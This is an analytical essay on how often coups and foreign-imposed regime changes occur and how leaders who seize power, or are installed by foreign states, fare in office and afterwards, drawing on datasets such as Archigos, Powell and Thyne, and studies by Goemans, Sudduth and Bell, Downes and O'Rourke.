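Using Powell and Thyne's list, The Hindu calculated that coups, evidently including failed ones, fell from an average of 12.3 a year in the 1960s to 2.44 a year in the 2010s. The second figure seems slightly too high. A ten-year count cannot average exactly 2.44, but 22 coups over nine years average about that, so the newspaper probably left out a year without coups. The average over the full decade would then be 2.2. About a quarter of the 490 attempts between 1950 and mid-2023 came in the 1960s, when many newly independent states had weak institutions.

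The decline was somewhat uneven. Powell and Thyne counted seven coups in the three years to December 2010 and almost three dozen over the decade. But when Zimbabwe's army moved against Robert Mugabe in November 2017, Pew Research Center described it as the world's first successful coup in three years.

Coups have been concentrated in a minority of countries. According to Pew Research Center, 77 countries had at least one successful coup between the Second World War and 2017. Thailand had ten, Bolivia and Syria eight each, and Argentina seven. Mexico and South Africa have had no successful or failed coups since 1950.

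Coup attempts are much more common under military regimes. Zhu's figures imply about 4 attempts per 100 country-years worldwide since 1950. Military regimes make up only 5.6% of those country-years but had over 22% of the coups, which implies about 16 per 100. The figure for dominant-party regimes is about 3. One possible explanation for the long decline is that far fewer countries have military governments than in the 1970s. It can't be the whole explanation, because frequent coups also produce military governments.

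### Coups since 2020

Coups have become more common again since 2020, mostly in Africa. Africa Defense Forum, a magazine published by the US military, reports that 11 African countries have had military takeovers since then. That number appears to include Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the attempts failed. The other nine are Burkina Faso, Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan.

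A list of takeovers cannot simply extend the Archigos series, because a takeover does not always remove a leader. In Chad in 2021, President Idriss Déby died after being wounded in fighting with rebels, and officers then installed his son, so the takeover did not remove Déby. In Sudan later that year, the general who led the coup, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, already chaired the council at the head of the state, so if he was the effective leader, there was no exit.

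Mali and Burkina Faso each lost two leaders to coups. If we leave out Chad and Sudan and add Myanmar, whose army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's government in 2021, we count ten removals between 2020 and 2025, or about 1.7 a year. This rough rate is about half the average of 3.5 a year that the Archigos codes give for 1945 to 2015. Coups have been more common in the recent wave than in the quiet years before it, but they are still much less common than during the Cold War.

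Coup counts also miss many irregular exits because they cover only removals by state insiders. Under the published rules, Ashraf Ghani of Afghanistan in 2021 and Bashar al-Assad of Syria in 2024 had irregular exits because rebels drove them out. Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh, who fled from mass protests in 2024, also had an irregular exit.

The latest case in Powell and Thyne's data is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. Soldiers fought forces loyal to the military ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, across the capital for several hours, and Russian forces intervened, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Tchiani survived, so there was no exit. Powell and Thyne entered the attempt provisionally and warned that larger updates would lead to "substantial revisions", so their recent totals are provisional too. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign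 Relations reported more than 490 coups since 1950, almost the same number that The Hindu had reported three years earlier.

It is unclear whether the wave will last. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop in which officers seize power promising to defeat insurgents, the war goes badly, and the junior soldiers who bear the losses turn against them. In Niger, Tchiani took power in 2023 blaming the elected government for insecurity, and deaths have since surged. The feedback loop would help explain repeated coups in the Sahel, but not the coups in Gabon or Madagascar, which had no comparable insurgency. In Guinea-Bissau, the junta that seized power in November 2025 promised a one-year transition and was still in charge when the year ended, as allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026)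 reports. If military regimes are the most prone to coups, juntas that stay in power make further coups more likely.

### Foreign removals come in clusters

The 2009 data include 72 foreign removals, or one every 22 months. Downes counts 120 leaders, using a wider category and a longer period. In the detailed codes, 45 removals after 1918 are listed as the result of foreign force, and foreigners were also responsible for five of those coded "other". If the main and detailed codes match, 45 to 50 of the 72 removals came between 1919 and 2004, and 22 to 27 between 1875 and 1918. That is roughly one every two years in both periods. There were far more states in the second period, so the risk per state fell.

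The rate of foreign removals varies widely around these averages, because most depend on an invasion or a wider war. In 1940 and 1941, the German invasions, the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states and the Anglo-Soviet invasion of Iran removed several leaders in little more than a year. After the attacks of September 2001, the Taliban's leader and Saddam Hussein lost power within 18 months of each other. Maduro and Ali Khamenei were removed eight weeks apart in 2026, although in separate operations.

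This clustering makes the average a poor guide to any particular year. At 0.6 removals per 100 years of rule, a typical leader's risk is well under 1% a year, but the risk is far higher for a leader at war with a much stronger state. A forecast that treated each removal as independent would also underestimate the chance of several in the same year, because one war can bring down several governments.

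## How leaders who seize power fare in office and afterwards

A leader's risk of losing power also depends on how they gained it. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who entered irregularly were over three times more likely than others to leave irregularly, though this effect faded with time in office. The Archigos codes for 1945 to 2015 show a gap of about the same size. Of the 308 leaders who entered irregularly, 158 left irregularly (51%), compared with 213 of the 1,472 who entered regularly (14%).

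These percentages are shares of leaders, not hazards, so a group with three times the hazard of irregular exit will not usually have three times the share of leaders who leave that way.

### Competing risks

A leader can lose power in several ways, but only the first one to happen counts. A president who loses an election and leaves in March cannot fall to a coup in June. Statisticians call these competing risks and give each kind of exit, k, its own hazard, hₖ. The chance that a leader has left in that way by time t is:

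Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

Here S(u) is the chance that the leader is still in office at time u. The formula multiplies the chance of lasting to each moment by the hazard of exit k at that moment, and the integral adds up the results. Every kind of exit lowers S, so the share of leaders who fall to coups depends partly on how many leave through elections, term limits or illness before a coup can happen.

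An example with invented rates shows how much this matters. Suppose the yearly hazard of irregular exit is 0.12 for leaders who seized power and 0.04 for other leaders, and the hazard of leaving in any other way is 0.15 for both groups. If these rates stay constant, the share who eventually leave irregularly is the irregular hazard divided by the total hazard, which is 0.12/0.27 for those who seized power and 0.04/0.19 for the others.

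| Irregular exit | Hazard of 0.12 | Hazard of 0.04 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 10.5% | 3.6% | 2.9 |
| Within 5 years | 32.9% | 12.9% | 2.6 |
| Eventually | 44.4% | 21.1% | 2.1 |

A hazard three times as high leads to a share only about twice as high in the long run. The usurpers' share would be three times as high, at 63%, only if their hazard were about 0.26, more than six times that of the others.

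The share of leaders who fall irregularly also depends on how quickly leaders leave in other ways. If leaders with an irregular hazard of 0.04 a year left in other ways at 0.40 a year, only 9% would ever fall irregularly. Many regular entrants are prime ministers who soon lose an election or their party's support, so part of the gap in the Archigos shares arises because they leave before anyone can overthrow them.

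### The first few years are the most dangerous

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) estimated the hazards of regular and irregular removal separately for 2,130 leaders in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of these, 1,319 left regularly and domestic opponents removed 477 irregularly. The model controls for the type of government, national income, growth, trade, population, war and the leader's age. It also includes a term for each country to account for unmeasured differences in how often countries lose leaders.

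The table shows the chances of irregular removal calculated from the estimates for leaders who stayed at peace. A mixed regime here is one between autocracy and democracy.

| Type of government | Entry | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Regular | 2.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Autocracy | Irregular | 8.9% | 15.3% | 20.9% |
| Mixed regime | Regular | 4.5% | 12.0% | 22.8% |
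| Mixed regime | Irregular | 14.8% | 24.9% | 33.2% |
| Parliamentary democracy | Regular | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Parliamentary democracy | Irregular | 3.3% | 5.9% | 8.2% |

Autocrats who entered office irregularly were 3.4 times as likely to fall irregularly in their first year as those who entered regularly, but only 1.5 times as likely over their first five years. The extra risk had disappeared by the end of the third year, since about 7% of the surviving autocrats in each group fell irregularly in the next two years.

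These figures describe what would happen if leaders could not leave in any other way. The method treats a leader who loses an election as if observation had stopped at that point, so the real shares are lower than those in the table. The difference is greatest in parliamentary democracies, where most prime ministers leave by regular means within five years.

### Replacing a regime or reshuffling it

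A guerrilla army that defeats a government and a general who pushes aside the head of his own junta both take power irregularly, but they start with different kinds of support. Sudduth and Bell (2018) argue in *The Rise Predicts the Fall* that entry through a rebel victory protects a leader, while entry through a coup within the junta does not.

One dataset covers 773 leaders from 141 countries who took power in dictatorships between 1950 and 2016 and held it for at least a week. Each leader came to power in one of eight ways, which fall into four groups.

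| Group | Kind of entry | Leaders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Selection or election with a precedent | 259 | Erich Honecker, East Germany, 1971 |
| Regular | First selection or election under a regime | 172 | Raúl Castro, Cuba |
| Reorganisation | Selection forced by a crisis | 88 | Hosni Mubarak, Egypt, 1981 |
| Reorganisation | Reshuffling coup | 95 | Hugo Banzer, Bolivia, 1971 |
| Replacement | Regime-changing coup | 108 | Augusto Pinochet, Chile, 1973 |
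| Replacement | Rebellion | 27 | Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua, 1979 |
| Replacement | Protest | 4 | – |
| Foreign | Installation by another state | 20 | Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan, 2001 |

A reshuffling coup changes the leader but mostly keeps the regime's institutions, while a regime-changing coup replaces them. Sudduth and Bell's groups do not match the Archigos codes exactly. Mubarak's entry after Sadat's assassination is regular under the Archigos rules, but Sudduth and Bell count it as an irregular reorganisation because the regime had to choose a leader in a crisis.

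Their data have eleven codes for how a leader's time in power ended, including one for leaders who were still in office. The last row of the table is the total minus the other exits.

| Outcome | Kinds of exit | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by a rival coalition | Regime-changing coup (66), protest (31), rebellion (28) | 125 |
| Removal by insiders | Reshuffling coup (83), legal removal (19) | 102 |
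| Removal that bypasses the leader's supporters | Foreign overthrow (24), assassination (19) | 43 |
| Resignation | Voluntary (378), ill health (8) | 386 |
| Natural death | Natural death | 53 |
| No exit | Still in power | 64 |

Because Sudduth and Bell ask which actor mattered most, the 24 foreign overthrows include Mosaddeq's in 1953, an irregular exit in Archigos.

For the main analysis, they left out 93 leaders whom they considered placeholders. They estimated each remaining leader's yearly chances of the six outcomes in the table, taking account of the leader's age and time in office, the economy, the type of dictatorship and recent conflicts.

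Leaders who had replaced a regime were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than those who came in through a reorganisation, though the evidence is clear only for defeats by a rival coalition. The gap in those defeats was widest at the start. The coefficients imply that in the first year, the odds of such a defeat (relative to staying in power) were about 13 times as high after a reorganisation as after a replacement, with a wide margin of error from about 5 times to almost 40. Dictators who entered regularly were also at greater risk than those who had replaced a regime, with odds about 7 times as high.

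Seizing power did not shorten leaders' time in office overall. About 60% of those who came in through a coup, civil war or protest were still in power three years later, roughly the same share as among dictators who entered regularly. But regular entrants more often fell to rival coalitions, while leaders who had overthrown a whole regime more often resigned voluntarily.

### Why overthrowing a regime can protect a leader

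Sudduth and Bell explain the difference through signalling. Dictators want to look strong whether or not they are, and rivals find it hard to tell how strong a dictator really is. Elections are absent or rigged, and people who privately oppose the ruler praise him in public because honesty is dangerous. Parades and propaganda reveal little about his strength, since a weak ruler can arrange them too.

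Overthrowing a government is a show of strength that is much harder to fake. The new leader's supporters have just taken serious risks and won, so a rival considering a rebellion or a coup has good reason to expect a hard fight. An heir hasn't shown this kind of strength. For example, Isabel Perón, Argentina's vice president, succeeded her husband, President Juan Perón, when he died in 1974. She faced several coup attempts, and one of them removed her from power less than two years later.

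The signal loses its value as a leader's supporters change. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan in 1989 with the help of Islamists, but later broke with them and jailed their leader, Hassan al-Turabi. By then, the 1989 coup was poor evidence of who would fight for him. Statistically, the advantage of having replaced a regime was no longer detectable after eight or nine years.

Even a recent signal deters only some threats. A lone assassin does not need to defeat the leader's supporters, and a foreign power that can overthrow the government is usually too strong to be deterred by them. Insiders already belong to the winning coalition. As the theory predicts, leaders who had replaced a regime were at first no safer than other dictators from assassins, foreign powers or their own colleagues.

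The distinction also changes the idea of a coup trap, the long-standing finding that one coup makes another more likely. Sudduth and Bell found that leaders who entered through a regime-changing coup were especially unlikely to fall to another one. The trap appeared among leaders who entered through a reshuffling coup, who were more likely to fall to further reshuffling coups. In their data, four Bolivian rulers in a row (Alfredo Ovando, Juan José Torres, Banzer and Juan Pereda) entered and left through reshuffling coups between September 1969 and November 1978. Pinochet, who replaced Chile's regime in 1973, stayed until 1990 and left voluntarily.

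One weakness is that coders must judge whether a coup changed the regime. They might label a coup regime-changing partly because its leader lasted long enough to rebuild institutions. The definition reduces this risk by requiring immediate changes. Rebel victories offer a better check because they are easy to identify without judging later reforms. Only 31 leaders came in through rebellion or protest, but they had about the same protection as those who came in through regime-changing coups.

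### What happens to leaders after they leave

How leaders lose office is closely related to what happens to them next. The table gives the most severe punishment that Goemans and colleagues recorded within a year of each exit.

| Manner of exit | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Imprisonment | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
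| Foreign-imposed | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Foreign states removed 72 leaders. These leaders escaped punishment about as rarely as those who fell to domestic opponents, but only one of the 72 was killed.

Some of the deaths recorded after irregular exits must have been part of the removal itself. The coding rules leave the fate blank for leaders who die in office. But lone assassins killed 24 leaders after 1918, and the table omits only 10 of the 577 irregular exits, so it must include at least 14 of those killings. Excluding all 24 would raise the unpunished share only from 19% to 20%.

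The one-year limit has the opposite effect because it leaves out later punishments. Zhu recounts that after Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana in 1979, his government executed eight people, including three former heads of state. One of them, Akwasi Afrifa, had left office in 1970, so his execution falls far outside the limit.

New rulers have a reason to punish the people they overthrow, because a deposed leader may gather supporters and return. Debs (2010) models this formally, with several factions deciding whether to remove a leader, whether to kill him, and how to divide what he controlled. A leader who is good at using violence cannot convincingly promise to give it up, so the more skilled he is, the more likely his successors are to kill him. *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* applies similar reasoning to military dictators. Their skills threaten another dictator more than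 they threaten elected leaders, who win office through votes. Military rulers can therefore expect milder treatment from a democracy, which gives them a reason to allow one.

Goemans and colleagues also looked at 56 transitions to democracy since 1974. The outgoing autocrat was punished in 16 of them, and those democracies were slightly more likely to collapse than the others. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that punishing a dictator endangers the democracy that follows.

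Leaders' prospects have been especially bad in Haiti, where Goemans and colleagues calculate that 64% of former leaders suffered punishment. Between December 1908 and July 1915, eight presidents in a row ended up in exile, in prison or dead. A mob dragged one of them from the French legation and tore him to pieces. People still competed for the presidency. Goemans and colleagues suggest that staying out of power could be just as dangerous for a prominent politician, since the winner might persecute them, and that the office at least offered a chance to get rich.

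### How fear of punishment changes a leader's choices

About 81% of leaders who left office irregularly were punished, compared with 7% of those who left regularly. A leader might therefore accept a greater chance of losing office in exchange for a safer exit.

The usurper in the earlier example has an irregular hazard of 0.12 a year and a rate of 0.15 for other exits. If all the other exits are regular, this ruler lasts 3.7 years on average and has a 40% chance of eventual punishment. If holding real elections halved the irregular hazard and doubled the regular one, the ruler would last only 2.8 years on average, but the chance of punishment would fall to 19%. A ruler who cared only about staying in office would refuse to hold the elections, while one who feared prison might well agree. Goemans notes that the political scientist Gary Cox had used the link between exits and punishment to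 help explain when authoritarian regimes hold elections.

The same fear can make war attractive. Leaders who started an international conflict had a hazard of irregular exit about 65% lower than leaders at peace, before counting the effect of how the conflict ended. One possible reason is that war sends potential plotters to the front. In 1978, Idi Amin of Uganda faced mutinies in his army and sent soldiers into Tanzania to pursue the rebels. Tanzania counter-attacked and drove him from power the next year.

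Goemans's estimates for the leader of a mixed regime who entered irregularly show both the appeal of conflict and the danger:

- **Staying at peace:** a 33% chance of irregular removal within five years.
- **Starting an international crisis and winning it:** 19%.
- **Starting a war and losing it:** 62%.

The estimate for a lost war is much firmer than the one for a won crisis, where the statistical evidence is weak. Leaders also choose their conflicts, so if insecure rulers mostly pick ones they expect to strengthen them, the figures overstate how much conflict would help a ruler chosen at random.

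Repression involves a similar trade-off. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2022), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, followed leaders in 69 African and Latin American states month by month from 1990 to 2006. Leaders were more vulnerable to coups when they repressed dissent less than expected for the size of the challenge, and more vulnerable to revolution when they repressed it far more than expected. A ruler who cracks down to reassure the army may therefore raise the risk of revolution.

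### Does the way in cause the way out?

Irregular entry might not cause any of the extra risk, and might only be a sign of a weak state. Poor countries with divided armies and weak courts tend to have many coups, so a leader who took power in one coup may lose it in another because of those conditions.

Goemans's results count against the strongest version of this argument, because the link remained after controlling for income, type of government and lasting differences between countries. But a temporary weakness, such as an economic collapse or a lost war, could produce two coups in three years, and controlling for lasting differences between countries would not account for that.

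The decline in risk over time does not settle the question either. Usurpers may become safer as they buy loyalty and remove rivals, which we would expect if their irregular entry had made them vulnerable. Or the weakest usurpers may fall early, leaving only strong ones to compare in later years.

Sudduth and Bell's results are harder to explain by state weakness alone. A regime that rebels have just overthrown was presumably weak, yet its conquerors were safer from rival coalitions than leaders who inherited power. Their study cannot separate the effect of the signal a leader sends by seizing power from the effect of the strength behind it, because either would produce the pattern they found. A loyal army protects its leader from rebels whether or not they have learned anything from how he took power, but it does not protect him from a plot by its own generals.

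A 2025 thesis by Zhu gives some support to those who doubt that how leaders take power matters much. Zhu compared how long leaders lasted after regular entries, coups and self-coups, excluding anyone who held power for less than 180 days, and found that the manner of entry had no statistically significant effect. The type of regime mattered more. Leaders of military regimes and of regimes built around one person faced a higher risk of removal than leaders of dominant-party regimes.

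Zhu's finding is weaker evidence against an effect of irregular entry than it seems. It concerns how long leaders last, not how they leave, and Sudduth and Bell also found little difference in overall survival. Excluding short spells also removes many of the leaders who fell in the first months, when irregular entry appears to matter most. The finding is a good reason to doubt that coup leaders who survive their first six months have unusually short tenures, but it is little evidence on whether they are more likely to lose power in a coup.

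Beger and colleagues tested irregular entry as a predictor in their forecasts for 2014, using a model that separates countries at real risk of an irregular change of leader from those that are practically immune. They expected irregular entry to put a country in the at-risk group, but the model estimated the opposite. This estimate deserves little weight because it is so extreme that it probably reflects a shortage of relevant cases since 2001.

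A better test might compare countries where a coup succeeded with similar countries where one narrowly failed. Both groups would have been weak enough for an attempt, but only the first would have a new leader who had taken power irregularly. But Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin found that dictators rapidly concentrate power after surviving a coup attempt, because the attempt gives them a motive and an opportunity. The rulers who survived would therefore have become more secure, and any difference between the groups would reflect both the new leaders' vulnerability and the old leaders' purges.

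## Forms of foreign-imposed regime change and what follows them

A ruler installed by a foreign army, unlike one who seizes power at home, has not shown that anyone in the country will fight for him. In *Catastrophic Success* (2023), the political scientist Alexander Downes studied foreign-imposed regime changes over the past two centuries. He found that they make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely in the target country, and that they do not reduce the chance of later conflict between the target and the state that intervened.

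### Which removals Downes counts

Downes counts a case as foreign-imposed regime change when one state's government removes another state's effective leader by force or coercion and the target remains formally sovereign. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, takes this definition from an earlier article by Downes and Jonathan Monten. Their data contained 107 cases. The earliest dates from 1821, when Austria drove revolutionaries out of power in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, and the latest is the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003. Downes's list has since grown to 120 leaders removed between 1816 and 2011. The political scientist James Lee Ray gives the same total for a period ending in 2008, but a difference of a case or two would hardly affect the results.

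States sometimes act together, so the 120 cases involve 153 interveners. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, an article by the campaign group World BEYOND War, counts them by country. The United States took part in 33 cases, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Prussia or Germany in 14, and France in 11. Guatemala comes next with eight, because Central American states often overthrew each other's governments in the nineteenth century.

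Downes and Archigos both identify the effective leader, but Downes includes removals that a foreign government arranged through local forces, so at least four of his cases are domestic under the Archigos rules. He also requires the target state to stay sovereign, which excludes some removals that Archigos codes as foreign.

| Leader removed | Archigos rules | Downes |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaddeq, Iran, 1953 | Irregular | Included |
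| Árbenz, Guatemala, 1954 | Irregular | Included |
| Allende, Chile, 1973 | Irregular | Included |
| Mobutu, Zaire, 1997 | Irregular | Included |
| Haile Selassie, Ethiopia, 1936 | Foreign-imposed | Excluded, because Italy annexed the country |

The codes for Árbenz, Mobutu and Haile Selassie, and the exclusion of Haile Selassie, come from applying the published definitions.

Under the Archigos rules, Mobutu fell to rebels with foreign support, while Downes treats the same war as an invasion by Rwanda and Uganda to install a ruler of their choice. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a researcher who merged the two datasets without checking would count Mobutu's fall twice, once as domestic and once as foreign.

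### Three forms

Downes divides regime changes by what the intervener did besides removing the ruler:

- **Replacing only the leader.** In Iran in 1953, Zahedi took over from Mosaddeq, but the monarchy and parliament remained.
- **Building new institutions.** The United States occupied Japan in 1945 and carried out a wide range of liberalising reforms.
- **Restoring a former ruler or regime.** The Allied victory in 1945 returned the Dutch government that Germany had driven into exile five years earlier.

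New institutions need not be democratic or lasting. In the 1860s, Napoleon III of France sent an army to Mexico and replaced a republic with a monarchy under an Austrian archduke, Maximilian. Interveners who sponsor elections have also tried to build institutions, even if the elections later stop, as they did in Afghanistan.

Replacing only the leader is the most common form of foreign-imposed regime change and the most likely to lead to civil war, according to *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash*, Responsible Statecraft's review of Downes's book. This form also best fits the 2026 capture of Maduro, which the international lawyer Philippa Webb compares with the seizure of Noriega.

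### Covert and overt attempts

Downes's list of 120 contains only successes, so it cannot be used to calculate how often attempts to remove a foreign leader work. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched the US National Archives, the National Security Archive and several presidential libraries for both successful and failed American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. Her *Covert Regime Change* (2018) reports 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones.

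Twenty-five of the covert attempts brought an American-backed government to power and 39 failed, a success rate of 39%. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, gives the rate for overt attempts as 66%, which must mean four out of six. With so few overt attempts, the gap could easily be due to chance. Even with more cases, it would be hard to interpret, because governments choose between secrecy and open force partly by how difficult they expect the job to be.

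The United States used several methods, sometimes against the same country. In the Dominican Republic, under presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, it tried:

- assassination
- support for a coup
- backing for dissident groups
- secret help for candidates in scheduled elections
- open intervention

Arming or funding dissidents against communist governments worked especially badly. The United States began fifteen such operations in 1949 and 1950, and thirteen had failed by 1956. Three more, begun between 1958 and 1961, also failed. O'Rourke dates the first success of this kind to Afghanistan in 1989. Counting that as a success is generous, because Soviet troops left that year but the rebels did not take Kabul until 1992. Downes and Monten leave the case out. Operations against governments outside the Soviet bloc succeeded about half the time, and the United States did best against weak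 democracies that were already its allies. Success rates therefore varied widely around the overall rate of 39%.

The true success rate could also be somewhat higher or lower, because some operations may still be secret. On the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs, O'Rourke said, "I don't think I got every case, but I think I got a lot." If the missing cases are mostly failures that nobody noticed, the true rate was below 39%.

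O'Rourke's category is wider than Downes's in one respect, since it includes covert support for a candidate in an election. If a foreign government secretly funds an opposition candidate who then wins a scheduled election, neither Archigos nor Downes's dataset records a foreign removal, because the defeated leader's exit is regular under the Archigos rules and nobody removed the leader by force in Downes's sense.

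### Armies that fall apart

Downes proposes two main ways in which toppling a foreign ruler leads to trouble. First, the target's army may disintegrate. After an invader defeats it, the soldiers take their weapons home or into the countryside, and some become the core of an insurgency against the new government. Downes sees this in Afghanistan after 2001 and Iraq after 2003.

Iraq is the more contested case, because many people blame the insurgency on the decision by Paul Bremer, the American administrator, to formally disband the Iraqi army in May 2003. If they are right, a wiser administrator could have prevented it. Downes points out that the army had already fallen apart during the invasion, so Bremer could not have kept it together. His order still made things worse, because it showed officers that they had no future in the new state. He might also have been able to call some units back,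 so the decision probably mattered more than Downes's argument suggests.

War also damages the rest of the state. In E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, the political scientist Dan Reiter lists wrecked capitals, factories and railways among the harms, along with the loss of people who ran everyday services. A new ruler then has to win support while the government can provide very little.

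The new ruler's side can also commit violence, even if the defeated army doesn't become an insurgency. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an excerpt from a 2011 essay by Downes, gives the example of Hungary in 1919. After a Romanian invasion unseated Béla Kun's communist government, the forces of his successor, Miklós Horthy, killed roughly 5,000 suspected communists.

### Leaders with two masters

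Downes's other mechanism applies even when the army survives. An imposed leader answers both to the foreign government that installed him and to the people he rules, and the two usually want different things. Downes and O'Rourke (2018) call this a Catch-22 in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*. If the leader pleases his foreign patron, people at home may take up arms against him, but if he turns against the patron, it may try to remove him too.

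Laurent Kabila faced both dangers. Rwanda and Uganda had put him in power in Zaire, which he renamed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a Rwandan officer ran his army. Many Congolese resented this, and in July 1998 Kabila ordered the foreign troops out. Within days, Rwanda and Uganda were backing a new rebellion against him, which grew into a war involving much of the region. A bodyguard shot and killed Kabila in 2001. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) uses the Congo wars as its main case study.

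Imposed dictators are the most exposed, because they usually have little support at home and depend more on their patron. Elected leaders have more domestic support, but that support also gives them a reason to defy the patron. Downes and O'Rourke point to a poll in which 81% of Iranians called developing the country's nuclear programme very important. A democratic Iran might therefore keep the policy Washington objects to most.

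Rivals also learn little about a new leader's own supporters from a foreign victory, unlike from the domestic revolts that Sudduth and Bell studied, so they have good reason to try again when the foreign troops leave. Maximilian's government in Mexico collapsed after France withdrew its army, and his opponents shot him in 1867.

### Civil war and violent removal

Downes measured the effect of foreign-imposed regime change on civil war by following each target for ten years afterward and comparing it with countries that had not had such a regime change. In his 2011 essay, he reported that more than 40% of the targets had a civil war within those ten years, or about 5% a year if the risk were constant.

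The 40% figure includes some civil wars in the target countries that would have happened anyway. Downes therefore estimated the yearly chance of civil war while controlling for other features of each country, and still found an increase. The increase was especially large when the intervener had replaced only the leader. He also examined whether the effect of building new institutions depended on how rich and ethnically divided the country was, and whether losing a war at the same time made civil war more likely.

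Downes studied how imposed leaders lose power, treating regular and irregular exits as competing risks. He analysed spells in office from 1875 to 2004, the years that the 2009 version of Archigos covers, and also followed leaders year by year from 1919. Imposed leaders were more likely than others to lose power irregularly. Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the CIA helped into power in Guatemala in 1954, ruled for three years before an assassin shot him in his palace.

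O'Rourke's results only partly support this account. Countries that the United States targeted covertly were more likely to have a civil war or mass killing in the following years, particularly where the government survived. In those cases, the removal of a leader cannot have caused the wars. A more likely reason is that many failed operations armed dissidents, which comes close to starting a civil war. Covert operations may therefore do as much damage through their methods as through the change of leader. These results do not bear on Downes's argument about defeated armies, which concerns overt invasions.

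### Relations with the intervener

States usually overthrow a foreign government hoping to get a friendlier one. Downes and O'Rourke tested whether they do, using every successful overt regime change of the past 200 years and every American covert attempt during the Cold War. They compared how often the intervening state and its target came into armed conflict over the next ten years with how often other pairs of states did.

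| Kind of regime change | Conflict over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Most successful regime changes | As likely as in other pairs |
| The intervener tried to promote democracy | As likely as in other pairs |
| The intervener installed a dictator | More likely |
| A covert attempt failed | More likely |

O'Rourke also found that governments the United States had covertly installed were no more likely than others to vote with it at the United Nations, adopt similar foreign policies or increase trade with it. Governments that survived an attempt at regime change moved further from the United States on all three.

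Relations may have improved after regime change even if conflict was only "as likely as in other pairs". Countries tend to overthrow governments with which they are already quarrelling, so without the regime change these pairs would probably have fought more than average. Statistical controls can correct for this earlier hostility only as far as they measure it.

Reiter reports a more favourable result from a 2008 study he wrote with Lo and Hashimoto, which found that imposing a new regime kept the peace after a war more reliably than sending peacekeepers did. This does not necessarily conflict with Downes and O'Rourke's findings. The 2008 study measured how long peace lasted between states that had just fought a war, while Downes and O'Rourke also included covert operations and interventions without a war. An invader that smashes the other side's army can expect some years of peace whoever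 rules there. Reiter observed that Iraq and Afghanistan would not be attacking their neighbours soon, but that both had many other problems.

### Does democracy follow?

Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined 70 foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. On average, the target countries made little democratic progress compared with similar countries and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. It made no difference whether the intervener was a democracy, and American interventions did no better than those of other democracies, according to International Security's summary of the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*.

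The chances of democracy were best, and much better than average, when the intervener sponsored elections or took other practical steps to build democratic institutions in a country where conditions were already favourable. Monten and Downes identify these conditions as a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some experience of representative government. Replacing only the leader was the least promising approach. The shah and Pinochet both came to power in coups with American backing, and neither wanted to risk losing power in a free election.

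Peceny objects that the list of cases is too narrow to settle the question. It omits foreign interventions that helped end civil wars, such as the one behind the 1995 Dayton peace agreement in Bosnia. Some countries became stable democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions. The list also omits American pressure on friendly governments, as in El Salvador in the 1980s, because the United States did not depose the ruler. Adding these cases might make foreign intervention look better for democracy. But Peceny accepts that a wider list would also have to include failed attempts, such as American support for the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, and that the additions could cancel each other out.

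This is a good objection to applying the study to all foreign efforts to spread democracy, but it is weaker against Monten and Downes's findings about removing leaders, since nobody removed a leader in El Salvador. Cases where foreigners overthrew a ruler are better evidence of whether overthrowing a dictator will produce a democracy.

### Do interveners choose unstable countries?

The most serious challenge to all these results is that interveners do not choose targets at random. If they mostly pick fragile states, civil wars will often follow even if the intervention has no effect.

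An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose fragile states have a 40% chance of civil war in any decade, stable states have a 5% chance, and regime change has no effect on either. If 80% of the targets and 20% of other countries are fragile, civil war will break out in 33% of the targets and 12% of the others, so regime change will appear to almost triple the risk.

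Matching is one way to deal with this. For each country that had a regime change, the researcher looks for one that did not but was similar in, for example, income, ethnic divisions and past political violence. In the invented example, 80% of the matched countries would also be fragile and 33% would also have civil wars, so the apparent effect would disappear. Downes used matched data to repeat his analyses of civil war, violent removal and later conflict, and his conclusions held.

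Matching made more difference in the study of democracy. Peceny describes three ways in which Monten and Downes tested whether efforts to build democratic institutions worked:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, without controls | Positive and statistically significant |
| Statistical model with all 6,618 observations | Strong positive relationship |
| Matched cases only | Positive, but significant only at the 10% level |

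Significance at the 10% level means that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong up to one time in ten, a weaker standard than the usual one in twenty. Peceny agrees with Monten and Downes that the matched results deserve more weight, because the large model includes thousands of observations of countries that barely resemble the targets. Interveners probably try hardest to build democracy where it already has a good chance. But matching also discards most of the data, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The matched result is better described as uncertain than as evidence that institution-building fails.

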